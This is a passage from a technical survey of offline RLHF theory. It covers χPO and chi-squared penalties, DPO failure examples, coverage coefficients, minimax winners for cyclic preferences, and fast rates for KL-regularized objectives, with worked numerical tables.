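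A short argument limits the density ratios. Probabilities sum to 1 under both policies, so at least one response to each prompt has a ratio of 1 or less. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ at any other response's ratio is at most R/β higher. Since φ(1) = 1, every ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, and therefore

z ≤ 1 + R/β.

With a KL penalty alone, the same argument gives only log z ≤ R/β, or z ≤ exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on z is 11 with the chi-squared term and about 22,000 without it. Halving β raises these limits to 21 and about 485 million.

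Suppose again that the reward model scores the plain and thorough answers correctly but gives the padded one 1.0 instead of 0.1. The table shows the policies each penalty produces from this faulty model and the reward each penalty would reach with an accurate one. The reference policy's reward is 0.56.

| β | Penalty | Padded answers, faulty model | True reward, faulty model | True reward, accurate model |
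|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | KL | 24% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | KL + chi-squared | 4% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | KL | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | KL + chi-squared | 13% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

At β = 0.1, the mixed penalty makes the policy too cautious when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues call the resulting loss "bias". Lowering β to 0.02 removes nearly all of it. Under the KL penalty, the same reduction lets a single error in the reward model dominate the policy, but the mixed penalty limits the damage.

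### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the policy that maximizes true reward minus the mixed penalty. It also assumes that for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards β φ(π / π_ref) of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than some V ≥ R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator π★ satisfies

J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × [ V e^(2R) √(C(π★) log(|Π|/δ) / n) + β C(π★) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / (βn) ].

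With a suitable β, the second and third terms are at most of the same order as the first, so about C(π★) log|Π| / ε² comparisons are enough, treating R and V as constants. The theorem measures loss in true reward, without a penalty. Because C(π_ref) = 1, it also limits how much worse the trained model can be than the reference policy. For bandits, the √(C/n) dependence matches the lower bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved for C ≥ 2.

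The proof treats π̂ as the result of optimizing a reward model, although χPO never trains one. The implicit reward is defined as r̂ = β φ(π̂ / π_ref). The optimality condition above then holds at π̂ with Z(x) = 0, so π̂ maximizes expected implicit reward minus the mixed penalty P(π). Every policy in the class likewise maximizes the objective defined by its own implicit reward, whether or not it fits the data.

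Since the χPO loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood, training makes r̂ accurate on the data. Its root-mean-square error in reward differences under π_ref, denoted Δ, shrinks like √(log(|Π|/δ) / n). The change-of-measure inequality then bounds the error under any policy π by √C(π) · Δ.

Since π̂ maximizes r̂ minus the penalty, its penalized score under r̂ is at least the comparator's. Replacing implicit rewards by true ones on both sides gives

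J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ [√C(π★) · Δ + P(π★)] + [√C(π̂) · Δ − P(π̂)].

The first bracket involves only the comparator, and its penalty is at most 1.5 β C(π★). The second contains the coefficient that forced earlier analyses to assume all-policy coverage, but now a penalty offsets it. Dropping the KL part of that penalty, which can only help, leaves

√C(π̂) · Δ − (β/2) C(π̂) ≤ Δ² / (2β),

plus β/2, which the bound on the comparator's penalty has room to absorb. The inequality holds for any value of C(π̂), because a quadratic in √C(π̂) with a negative leading coefficient has a largest value, which it reaches when √C(π̂) = Δ/β. If the policy moves farther from π_ref, the penalty grows faster than the possible error. A KL penalty would not produce this cancellation, since it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratios.

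The total is

J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π★) · Δ + 1.5 β C(π★) + Δ² / (2β).

(The published proof uses the inequality KL ≤ D_χ² at one point, which is false for "always plain" in the first table. The correct version, KL ≤ 2 D_χ², changes only the constant in the bias term.)

The rate can be faster still if policies are scored by reward minus the penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that about 1/ε comparisons are then enough for any strongly convex penalty, including chi-squared, regardless of coverage.

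### Choosing β

As β increases, the bias term 1.5 β C(π★) grows and the overoptimization term Δ² / (2β) shrinks. The remaining term does not depend on β, and it equals 0.022 when Δ = 0.01 and C(π★) = 5.

| β | Bias | Overoptimization | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| 0.0026 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.061 |
| 0.02 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.175 |

The bound is smallest, at about 2.7 √C(π★) · Δ, when β = Δ / √(3C(π★)). Choosing this β requires knowing the coverage of the comparator, which is usually the unknown best policy. Setting β in proportion to Δ avoids the need to know C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with C² instead of C, which is a hundred times as many when C = 100.

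Huang and colleagues also prove that some β gives the better rate against all comparators at once. However, this β depends on the true reward and coverage of every policy, and they do not know how to select it from the data. Developers would therefore have to try several values and judge the results, which may require new labels.

The guarantee also does not improve when the rewards have a simple structure. For example, it gives no useful bound for a policy that gives the best response in Zhu and colleagues' linear example, because that policy's density ratio is infinite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods have tighter coverage coefficients that reflect the structure of the reward class, and that their own proof techniques do not seem to achieve these.

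### Is bounded implicit reward a hidden coverage assumption?

If implicit rewards differ by at most V, the argument that bounded the density ratios applies to every policy in the class, so no policy has a ratio above 1 + V/β. This bound implies all-policy coverage, which χPO was meant to avoid assuming.

Huang and colleagues reply that the restriction does not exclude the learner's target, the best policy under the mixed penalty, because that policy has no ratio above 1 + R/β. One can therefore discard all policies with larger implicit reward gaps and still have the target in the class. DPO's target can have ratios as large as exp(R/β), so any class that contains it may have an exponentially large coefficient.

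The proof of the theorem uses a cancellation as well as this limit on the ratios. With the limit alone, substituting V/β for the all-policy coefficient in the older bound gives an error of order Δ/√β. Adding the bias βC(π★) and choosing the best β gives a loss that shrinks like n^(−1/3), so the number of comparisons would grow like 1/ε³. The cancellation improves this to 1/ε².

Enforcing the limit is harder than assuming it, because it requires checking pairs of responses for every policy in the class. χPO clips the difference in implicit reward for each compared pair. Clipping each response's implicit reward separately does not work, because implicit rewards differ from rewards by the unknown shift Z(x), so the clip might remove the target. With clipped differences, the error on the data does not depend on V, but the proof introduces V again when it converts them back into the unclipped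 differences that define the policy.

A two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, removes V. It fits a reward model with values between 0 and R, then optimizes a policy against it with a chi-squared penalty, for example with PPO. The method doesn't need to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, so it can drop the KL term. Huang and colleagues replace the density ratio in the penalty with π / (π_ref + ηπ), which is at most 1/η. Without this change, a few prompts with very large ratios could dominate the average penalty over a finite set of prompts, and the guarantee would again depend on all-policy coverage. The method also needs unlabeled prompts, which are usually cheap to collect.

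### Four responses, one wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with one of the two prompts from their counterexample to the supervised term. On this prompt, two reward functions differ on which of two rare responses is good.

With n = 10, each rare response has probability 0.05 under π_ref. In about 12% of datasets, neither appears in any comparison, and maximum likelihood may then return the wrong reward function. The table shows the policies that result from this mistake when β = 0.1.

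| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Weak | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Rare and good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |

The expected true reward is 0.30 for π_ref, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. Neither method can identify which rare response is good. But the data cover the safe response well, with C = 2, and χPO mostly produces that response.

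The difference grows with more data. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the bad response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it only 0.5% of the time. This is because the bad response has probability 1/(2n) under π_ref, and χPO's limit on density ratios lets it multiply that probability by at most 1 + 1/β = 21.

DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, as it did in Song and colleagues' example. In that example, the lost probability went to a better unseen response, but here it goes to a worse one.

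### Why no choice of β rescues DPO

If this were the only prompt, a larger β would fix DPO's failure. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.11, DPO gives the safe response 98% of the time even with the wrong reward function. But a large β hurts performance on the counterexample's second prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others.

Suppose the two prompts are equally common and n = 10,000. On the first prompt, β must exceed 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054. On the second, the safe response has an advantage of 0.038, and π_ref gives it half the time. DPO with β = 0.054 raises that probability only to two thirds, and a larger β raises it less.

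The next table compares DPO's lowest loss over all β with χPO's loss at β = 1/√n. Both losses are relative to always giving the safe response, in the case where training has selected the wrong reward function.

| n | DPO, best β | χPO, β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

The small advantage shrinks as n grows, so the problem stays hard for DPO at every sample size. As with the supervised term, this rules out a general single-policy guarantee for DPO but does not show how often such problems arise in language models.

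### Summaries of Reddit posts

Huang and colleagues tested χPO in one small experiment, training Pythia-1B on about 93,000 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. For 512 held-out prompts, they used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' summaries with those in the fine-tuning data. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
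| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods did about equally well. χPO did better when training was longer or the penalty weaker, as the theory predicts. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate fell almost to zero, while χPO's stayed near 50%. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is more robust, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

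Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because its penalty is DPO's penalty plus another term. The χPO models stayed much closer to π_ref than the DPO models did at the same β. DPO with a β above 0.05 might have held up better under longer training, but the experiment did not include it.

Five of the six χPO results, including the 48.0% and 50.6%, also used a different link function from the one in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found that large density ratios could make training unstable, so they replaced z + log z with z^α + γ log z and searched over two values each of α and γ. All five of these results used α = 1/4. The remaining run, with β = 0.05 and two passes, used z + log z and beat DPO by about 6 points. The modified link function corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared in strength. Huang and colleagues expect it to have a single-policy guarantee with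 a slower rate, but they do not write out the proof.

The original link function is hard to use because responses are long. A 10% rise in the probability of each of 100 tokens gives a density ratio of nearly 14,000. With β = 0.05, the implicit reward is then about 690, far outside the clipped range for rewards between 0 and 1. The clipped loss has no gradient there, so the pair stops contributing to training. Raising the density ratio to the power 1/4 reduces it to about 11.

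The theory's target policy is also very close to the reference policy. For β = 0.05 and R = 1, no density ratio exceeds 21, so the policy can raise the probability of each token in a 100-token response by only 3% on average. Its KL divergence from π_ref is at most log 21, or about 3. In Song and colleagues' experiments on the same summarization task, DPO's divergence was 45 for a model of similar size. A smaller β would loosen the limit, but allowing a ratio of 14,000 requires a β below 0.0001.

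The results come from one small model and one task, so they do not establish how χPO performs on larger models or in general chat.

### Chi-squared penalties beyond offline training

Work on reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards independently supports the chi-squared penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Optimizing the proxy can break this correlation and leave the true reward lower than under the base policy, which the paper defines as reward hacking.

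The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again explains why C matters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and changing policy can shift the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)). Hence

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))] / ρ.

For ρ = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4 when C = 2, but does not guarantee any true gain when C = 5.

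Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. A chi-squared penalty was usually less sensitive to the choice of β than a KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward. In the simulations, where actions affect later states, they penalized differences in the states the policy reached as well as in its actions. These experiments used online reinforcement learning, so they support the choice of penalty but do not test χPO's loss. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory to online training with a general family of penalties that includes chi-squared.

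### When another model generated the data

χPO's guarantee assumes that π_ref generated the compared responses. If other models did, the penalty measures distance from the wrong distribution.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a problem with three responses in which this matters. The initial model gives each response a third of the time, but the dataset contains many examples of the best response and sometimes only one comparison with a bad one. By chance, the annotator may prefer the bad response in that comparison. With probability at least about 10%, DPO then loses more than 0.15 in expected reward for any β, however many comparisons there are, and so does χPO for any β up to 1/3.

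The chi-squared penalty cannot help much here. Since π_ref gives each response probability 1/3, no density ratio can exceed 3, even for the response that is rare in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian note that this result does not contradict χPO's theorem, which assumes that the responses were sampled from π_ref. If developers know the probabilities under the policy that generated the responses, they can use that policy as π_ref, and the theorem applies again. They rarely know these probabilities for a dataset collected from many models.

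In a second construction, the initial model is already good because it often gives the best response, but that response is rare in the data, and an unlucky label makes it look bad. With the same probability of at least about 10%, DPO, DPO with a supervised term, and χPO with β up to 1 all make the model worse by more than 0.1. Ordinary pessimism would not prevent this, because it protects only against doing worse than policies that the data cover.

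Rashidinejad and Tian also criticize the four-response example, in which DPO changes the probabilities of responses that never appear in the data. If each response had its own parameter, gradient descent would not change the parameters of the two unseen responses. This makes the example less relevant to small problems with separate parameters, but the criticism has less force for language models, where all responses share parameters and training on some changes the probabilities of others.

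### Private and corrupted labels

Preference labels can reveal what annotators believe, and some labels may be wrong or malicious. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, extend χPO to both problems by changing the loss. They keep the link function z + log z but replace the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label, known as the Brier score. This loss never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one label. (With clipping, χPO's logarithmic loss is also bounded, at about 2.1 for R = 1, but its bound grows with R.)

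To protect annotators, the method flips some labels at random before the learner sees them. With privacy parameter s, each label keeps its true value with probability e^s / (1 + e^s), so a smaller s means stronger privacy. Write the labels as +1 and −1. Random flipping shrinks their average by a factor of

c = (e^s + 1) / (e^s − 1),

and the loss multiplies each label by c to undo this. The multiplication also amplifies the noise. The guarantee still depends only on the comparator's coverage, but the statistical error grows by a factor of c, so the number of comparisons grows by c². For s = 1, the method keeps 73% of the labels and needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons. For s = 0.1, it keeps 52% and needs about 400 times as many.

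If an adversary can also replace a fraction α of the labels, the error bound depends on whether this happens before or after the privacy step. Corruption before that step adds a term proportional to √α, and corruption after it adds one proportional to √(αc), because the learner also multiplies the corrupted labels by c. For α = 0.01 and s = 1, √α is 0.10 and √(αc) is 0.15. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the order changes the actual error, but Zhou and colleagues believe it does because a matching result exists for mean estimation.

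Neither error shrinks as the dataset grows, and both are multiplied by e^(2R) (V/R) √C(π★). With R = 1, V = 2 and C(π★) = 5, this factor is 33. Even ignoring the remaining constants, the bound is then below 0.1 only if fewer than about one label in 100,000 is corrupt. Random flips at a known rate are much less harmful than adversarial ones, because the learner can correct for them as it does for the privacy step, and the loss still shrinks like 1/√n.

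Zhou and colleagues also consider a trusted learner that sees the original data but must not reveal any single prompt, response or label through the trained model. It selects a policy at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the policy's loss rises. Because the loss is bounded, one comparison can change these probabilities only slightly. The statistical error grows by a factor of 1 + 1/√s, which is about 4 for s = 0.1, compared with 20 when annotators' labels are flipped first. Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from such a distribution over language models, so Zhou and colleagues present the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

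## 2022 to 2024: preferences that no single reward can explain

The guarantees so far, including the one for χPO, assume that every response has a reward and that annotators usually prefer the response with the higher one. This assumption can fail even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose annotators compare a plain answer, a thorough one and a witty one. From best to worst, a third of them rank the answers plain, thorough, witty, another third rank them thorough, witty, plain, and the rest rank them witty, plain, thorough. Then two thirds of annotators prefer plain to thorough, two thirds prefer thorough to witty, and two thirds prefer witty to plain. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate in each pair.

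It is unclear how often language model data contain such cycles. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence of cycles in human decisions and note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. The 70% figure is weak evidence of cycles, because even the true reward function predicts only 73% of labels when rewards differ by 1. They also trained a model that reads both responses together and outputs a preference. It scored 94.8% on a test of reasoning, compared with 87.8% for a reward model trained from the same Llama 3 8B model on the same data, but the two were about equal on ordinary chat. The gain in reasoning may come from reading the responses side by side, even if the data contain no cycles.

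### The minimax winner and the duality gap

Without rewards, "best policy" needs a new definition. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′, and define the margin

ℓ(π, π′) = 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1,

which is 1 for a certain win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a certain loss. The minimax winner is the policy whose worst margin against any rival is highest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses its other common name, the von Neumann winner. In the example, "always plain" has a margin of −1/3 against "always witty". A policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every rival, so it is the minimax winner. If responses do have rewards, always giving the best response is a minimax winner, so the definition extends the old goal.

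The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this goal:

DG(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π) − min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

Since ℓ(π, π′) = −ℓ(π′, π), the gap is twice the margin of the policy's strongest rival. The gap is 0 for the minimax winner and 2/3 for "always plain". A gap of g means that some rival beats the policy with probability 1/2 + g/4.

### Why data on the winner are not enough

When responses have rewards, data that cover the best policy are enough, because a learner can compare the covered policies and ignore the rest. But the minimax winner is defined by how it fares against all other policies, including those the data do not cover. Two covered policies may look equally good in the data even though a third, uncovered policy beats only one of them.

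In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) identified this problem in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their example, each player has two actions, and the table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 or 1 (no data) | 0.75 |

At equilibrium, both players play 1 if the missing payoff is 0 and 2 if it is 1. Each of these pairs makes up a third of the data, but we cannot tell from them which is the equilibrium. For any strategies the learner chooses, the duality gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25.

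The missing cell shows what happens when one player leaves the equilibrium and the other stays. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage, which means the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the opponent. Under this condition, the duality gap of their pessimistic algorithm shrinks like 1/√n. They also prove that if the data miss even one such deviation, some games are impossible to learn, although others may still be easy. Their bound grows with the number of possible actions, so it is not directly useful for language models.

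Unilateral coverage is very demanding when π_ref generates both responses in each pair. In the earlier example, π_ref gives the plain, thorough and padded answers with probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. If the thorough answer is the winner, its density ratio is only 5. But the rivals include a policy that always gives the padded answer, and the ratio for the pair (padded, thorough) is 1/(0.01 × 0.20) = 500, which is larger than the all-policy coefficient of 100.

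### An impossibility theorem for preferences

Preference games have a symmetry that the games of Cui and Du lack, since both players choose from the same responses and every policy ties with itself. Huang and colleagues proved that single-policy coverage is insufficient even with this symmetry. They construct two preference models and a reference policy for which the minimax winner's worst-case density ratio is at most 2 under either model. But every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 under one of the models, however large the dataset. This holds even if the algorithm is given the two models as the only possibilities.

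The construction has one prompt and four responses. All pairs tie except those involving response 4.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Against response 4, model A | Against response 4, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | ties | always loses |
| 2 | 50% | always loses | ties |
| 3 | 0% | always wins | always loses |
| 4 | 0% | ties | ties |

The only informative comparisons in the data are between responses 1 and 2, and their labels are coin flips under both models. Always giving response 1 is a minimax winner under model A, and always giving response 2 is one under model B. The data cover both policies well but cannot distinguish the models. Response 3 is needed because, without it, a learner could always give response 4, which never loses to responses 1 or 2. Under model A, response 3 always beats response 4.

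The error follows from a short calculation. If a policy gives the responses probabilities p₁ to p₄, its duality gap is 2 max(0, p₂ − p₃, p₄) under model A and 2(p₁ + p₃) under model B. The maximum is at least the average of p₂ − p₃ and p₄, so the two gaps add up to at least

(p₂ − p₃ + p₄) + 2(p₁ + p₃) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1.

Because the data look the same under both models, the expected gap must be at least 1/2 under one of them, which means a rival that wins at least 62.5% of the time. The theorem's 1/8 is lower because the published proof uses a looser argument. (One of the two cases in that proof should also begin at 1/4, not 1/2.)

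This could not happen under Bradley-Terry, where a tie between responses 1 and 2 would mean that they had equal rewards. They would then do equally well against response 4, and the choice between them would not matter.

### Pessimism about every rival

Ye and colleagues gave a positive result for a game that includes the KL penalty, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had also studied. The first player maximizes, and the second minimizes,

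J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Both players have the same unique equilibrium policy π★. The loss of a learned policy is the equilibrium value minus the policy's value against its strongest opponent.

Their method extends the confidence-set approach of Zhan and colleagues from rewards to preferences. Each policy's score is now its lowest value over all rivals as well as over all preference models in the confidence set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

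4 √( 2 C log(N/δ) / n ),

where N is the number of preference models in the class. The coefficient C compares the squared error in the predicted win rate of π★ against a rival with the mean squared error on the data, for whichever rival and model make the ratio largest.

As in the proof for bandits, the learned policy's loss is at most the amount by which the score underestimates π★'s value. But the score evaluates π★ against the policy that performs best against it under the pessimistic model, so the data must also cover that pairing, which unilateral coverage guarantees.

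With C = 5, a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, about 270,000 comparisons guarantee a loss below 0.1. The bound does not grow exponentially with the range of rewards, because the method never converts preference probabilities back into rewards.

The KL penalty also makes extreme rivals less of a problem, because it limits the strongest rival's density ratios to exp(1/β), the same limit as for rewards between 0 and 1. But the theorem still takes the maximum over all rivals. Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small in practice. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, one of which had generated training data for the other. They concluded that they were unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a fixed dataset and turned to collecting new labels.

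### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues aim for the minimax winner itself, without a penalty in the score, and replace the search over a confidence set with repeated regression. Their algorithm, iterative χPO, first fits a single preference model ℓ̂ to the n comparisons by least squares. It also samples m pairs of responses from π_ref, which need no labels. Starting from π_ref, each round then has two steps:

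1. For each prompt, sample a response b from the current policy and treat ℓ̂(a, b) as the reward of every other response a.
2. Fit a new policy by regression on the unlabelled pairs, so that the difference in its implicit rewards matches a weighted average of the old difference and the difference in these new rewards.

The implicit rewards use χPO's link function, which keeps density ratios from growing exponentially. The weight on the new rewards is η/(1 + η) for a small step size η, so the policy changes slowly.

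After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. Averaging is necessary because self-play can cycle. For example, if the current policy always gives the plain answer, the best reply is the witty one, the best reply to the witty one is the thorough one, and the best reply to the thorough one is the plain one again. No policy in this sequence is the minimax winner, but their average is. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) cites a proof that the average of the policies from a similar self-play method approximates the minimax winner.

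The guarantee involves the set Π_C of policies whose chi-squared divergence from π_ref is at most C on every prompt. Up to constants and with high probability, the duality gap is at most

S(C) + C · [ V log(|Π|/δ) / √m + log(|Π| |L| / δ) / √n ]

for every C ≥ 1. Here |L| is the number of candidate preference models, and V bounds the differences in implicit reward that the regression uses. S(C) is how much better the strongest rival does against the learned policy than the strongest rival in Π_C does. If some covered rival is nearly as strong as any other, S(C) is small and the bound is useful. In the four-response construction, response 4 is the dangerous rival and no finite C includes it, so S(C) stays large and the bound does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

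Huang and colleagues describe this condition as much weaker than unilateral coverage. Unlike single-policy coverage, however, it depends on the output of training and on unknown preferences, so nobody can check it beforehand. If every policy has a chi-squared divergence of at most C, then S(C) is zero, and the number of comparisons needed grows like C²/ε². (The paper gives C/ε², which does not follow from its bound.)

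Each round is ordinary supervised learning, but the theorem requires many rounds. It sets the number of rounds to T = mn / (nV² + m), which is 20,000 for n = m = 100,000 and V = 2. The final mixture would also require keeping 20,000 versions of the policy.

### A weaker goal and a faster rate

Pessimism about every rival can also produce bad policies. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses and no KL penalty. The data establish that response 1 always beats response 2, but never include response 3. Response 3 might always beat the other two, in which case only response 3 itself, which ties, avoids certain defeat against it. Response 1 might equally well always beat response 3. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses responses 1 and 3 half the time each, although nothing is known about response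 3. Pessimism about rewards would have given response 3 a low score, and the policy would have avoided it.

Their remedy is to consider only rivals that the data cover, which include every policy whose density ratios are at most √C. In the example, the policy then always gives response 1. In general, the learned policy wins against any covered rival with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where ε bounds the average disagreement on the data among the preference models that remain plausible. For C = 25 and ε = 0.0001, it wins at least 40% of the time. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the policy may still lose badly to an uncovered rival.

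Gupta and colleagues also built a practical approximation, P3O, which trains the policy and an adversarial preference model against each other. On summarization and assistant tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, the quality of P3O's outputs did not decline with further training. DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method needed strong KL penalties to avoid a decline, and their outputs were worse than P3O's.

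In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) improve the rate for the KL-regularized game. They fit the payoffs by least squares and solve the resulting game without pessimism. Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the KL-regularized objective. Against a fixed rival, a policy's loss equals β times its KL divergence from the best reply. If each estimated payoff is wrong by at most e, the divergence is at most (e/β)²/2, and the loss is at most e²/(2β). With β = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0125. Without the KL penalty, it could reach 2e = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry of the game to control the errors when both players' policies are learned. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via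 KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

| Method | Rivals that count | Coverage condition | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | all, with a KL penalty | equilibrium policy against every rival | search over policies, rivals and preference models |
| Iterative χPO | all, without a penalty | a near-strongest rival of the learned policy | many rounds of regression |
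| Gupta and colleagues | only covered ones | none for other rivals | adversarial training as an approximation |
| Zhang and colleagues | all, with a KL penalty | equilibrium policy against every rival | least squares, then self-play |

The self-play version of Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the 1/n rate but adds an optimization error of order 1/√T after T rounds. Neither version weakens the coverage condition of Ye and colleagues in substance, because the data must still cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every rival policy. Huang and colleagues list finding the tightest possible guarantee for general preferences as an open problem.

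## Late 2024 to 2026: how many samples the regularized objective requires

When policies are scored by true reward, no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε² rate in the worst case. Starting in November 2024, a series of papers proved that about 1/ε labels can be enough when the score is reward minus the KL penalty. Most of these theorems assume that the learner receives a noisy numerical reward for each response, such as a rating, and only some extend to comparisons.

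### Why a small error costs its square

Let r̂ be a learned reward and π̂ the policy that maximizes expected r̂ minus the KL penalty. Its loss on the penalized score is exactly

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) = β KL(π̂ ‖ π_β).

As in the KL-regularized preference game, the penalty is curved, so the loss from a small error scales roughly with the error's square. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, suppose r̂ is right except that it undervalues the thorough answer. Undervaluing it by 0.1 lowers the regularized objective by 0.0100, by 0.05 lowers it by 0.0021, and by 0.025 lowers it by 0.0005. If only reward counts, a learner that must pick one of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.05 loses the full 0.05 when an error reverses their order.

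Earlier proofs missed this because they used only the fact that π̂ maximizes its own objective. The KL terms then cancel, and what remains is the average absolute error in the reward, which shrinks like 1/√n. Zhao and colleagues kept the KL terms and showed that

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[(r̂ − r)²],

where the average is over responses from an "in-between" policy, the optimal policy for some weighted average of r and r̂. The mean squared error under π_ref shrinks like 1/n, so the loss does too if the data cover the in-between policy. That policy depends on the errors in r̂, however, and nobody knows it in advance. The later papers differ mainly in how they deal with it.

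### Coverage of a reward class

These papers often measure coverage by what the reward class allows instead of by density ratios. For a prompt x and response a, take any two reward functions g and h in the class and compute

(g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / E_ref[(g − h)²].

D²(x, a) is the largest value over all pairs of reward functions. If it is small, two reward functions that agree on the data cannot differ much on response a to prompt x. The all-policy coefficient is the largest D² over all prompts and responses, and the single-policy coefficient is the average D² over responses from the optimal policy π_β.

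If each response can have any reward, D² for a single prompt is 1/π_ref(a), which is 1.27 for the plain answer, 5 for the thorough one and 100 for the padded one. The all-policy coefficient is therefore 100, while the single-policy coefficient for β = 0.1 is 4.4. If the reward is instead a linear function of the feature used earlier (0, 3 and −4 for the three answers) plus an unknown constant, the all-policy coefficient falls to about 14.

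D² can be the larger measure. With unrestricted rewards, the single-policy coefficient equals the number of prompts times the number of responses, even for π_ref, because each prompt-response pair counts separately. D² is useful for language models only if the reward class generalizes across responses.

### The first fast rate needed a second round of labels

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues is not purely offline. It labels m responses from π_ref, fits a reward and computes the corresponding policy. It then labels n responses from that policy and refits the reward to both batches. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the reward class, it needs

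m ≈ D²/β² and n ≈ 1/(βε),

where D² is the all-policy coefficient. The first batch only has to make the reward accurate to within β everywhere. The in-between policy then has a density ratio of at most e⁴, about 55, relative to the policy that generated the second batch, so the second batch covers it whatever D² is.

Coverage thus adds to the number of labels required instead of multiplying it. With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, each batch has about 10,000 labels. By the same argument, a learner restricted to data from π_ref would need D²/(βε) labels, or about a million. The paper also proves that any algorithm, even one that chooses its own responses, in general needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² labels, times the logarithm of the size of the class.

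The theorem for comparisons has the same form, with D² adapted to reward differences, but both batches are larger by a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 for B = 1 and 148 for B = 5.

### KL-PCB: a fast rate when the data cover only the optimal policy

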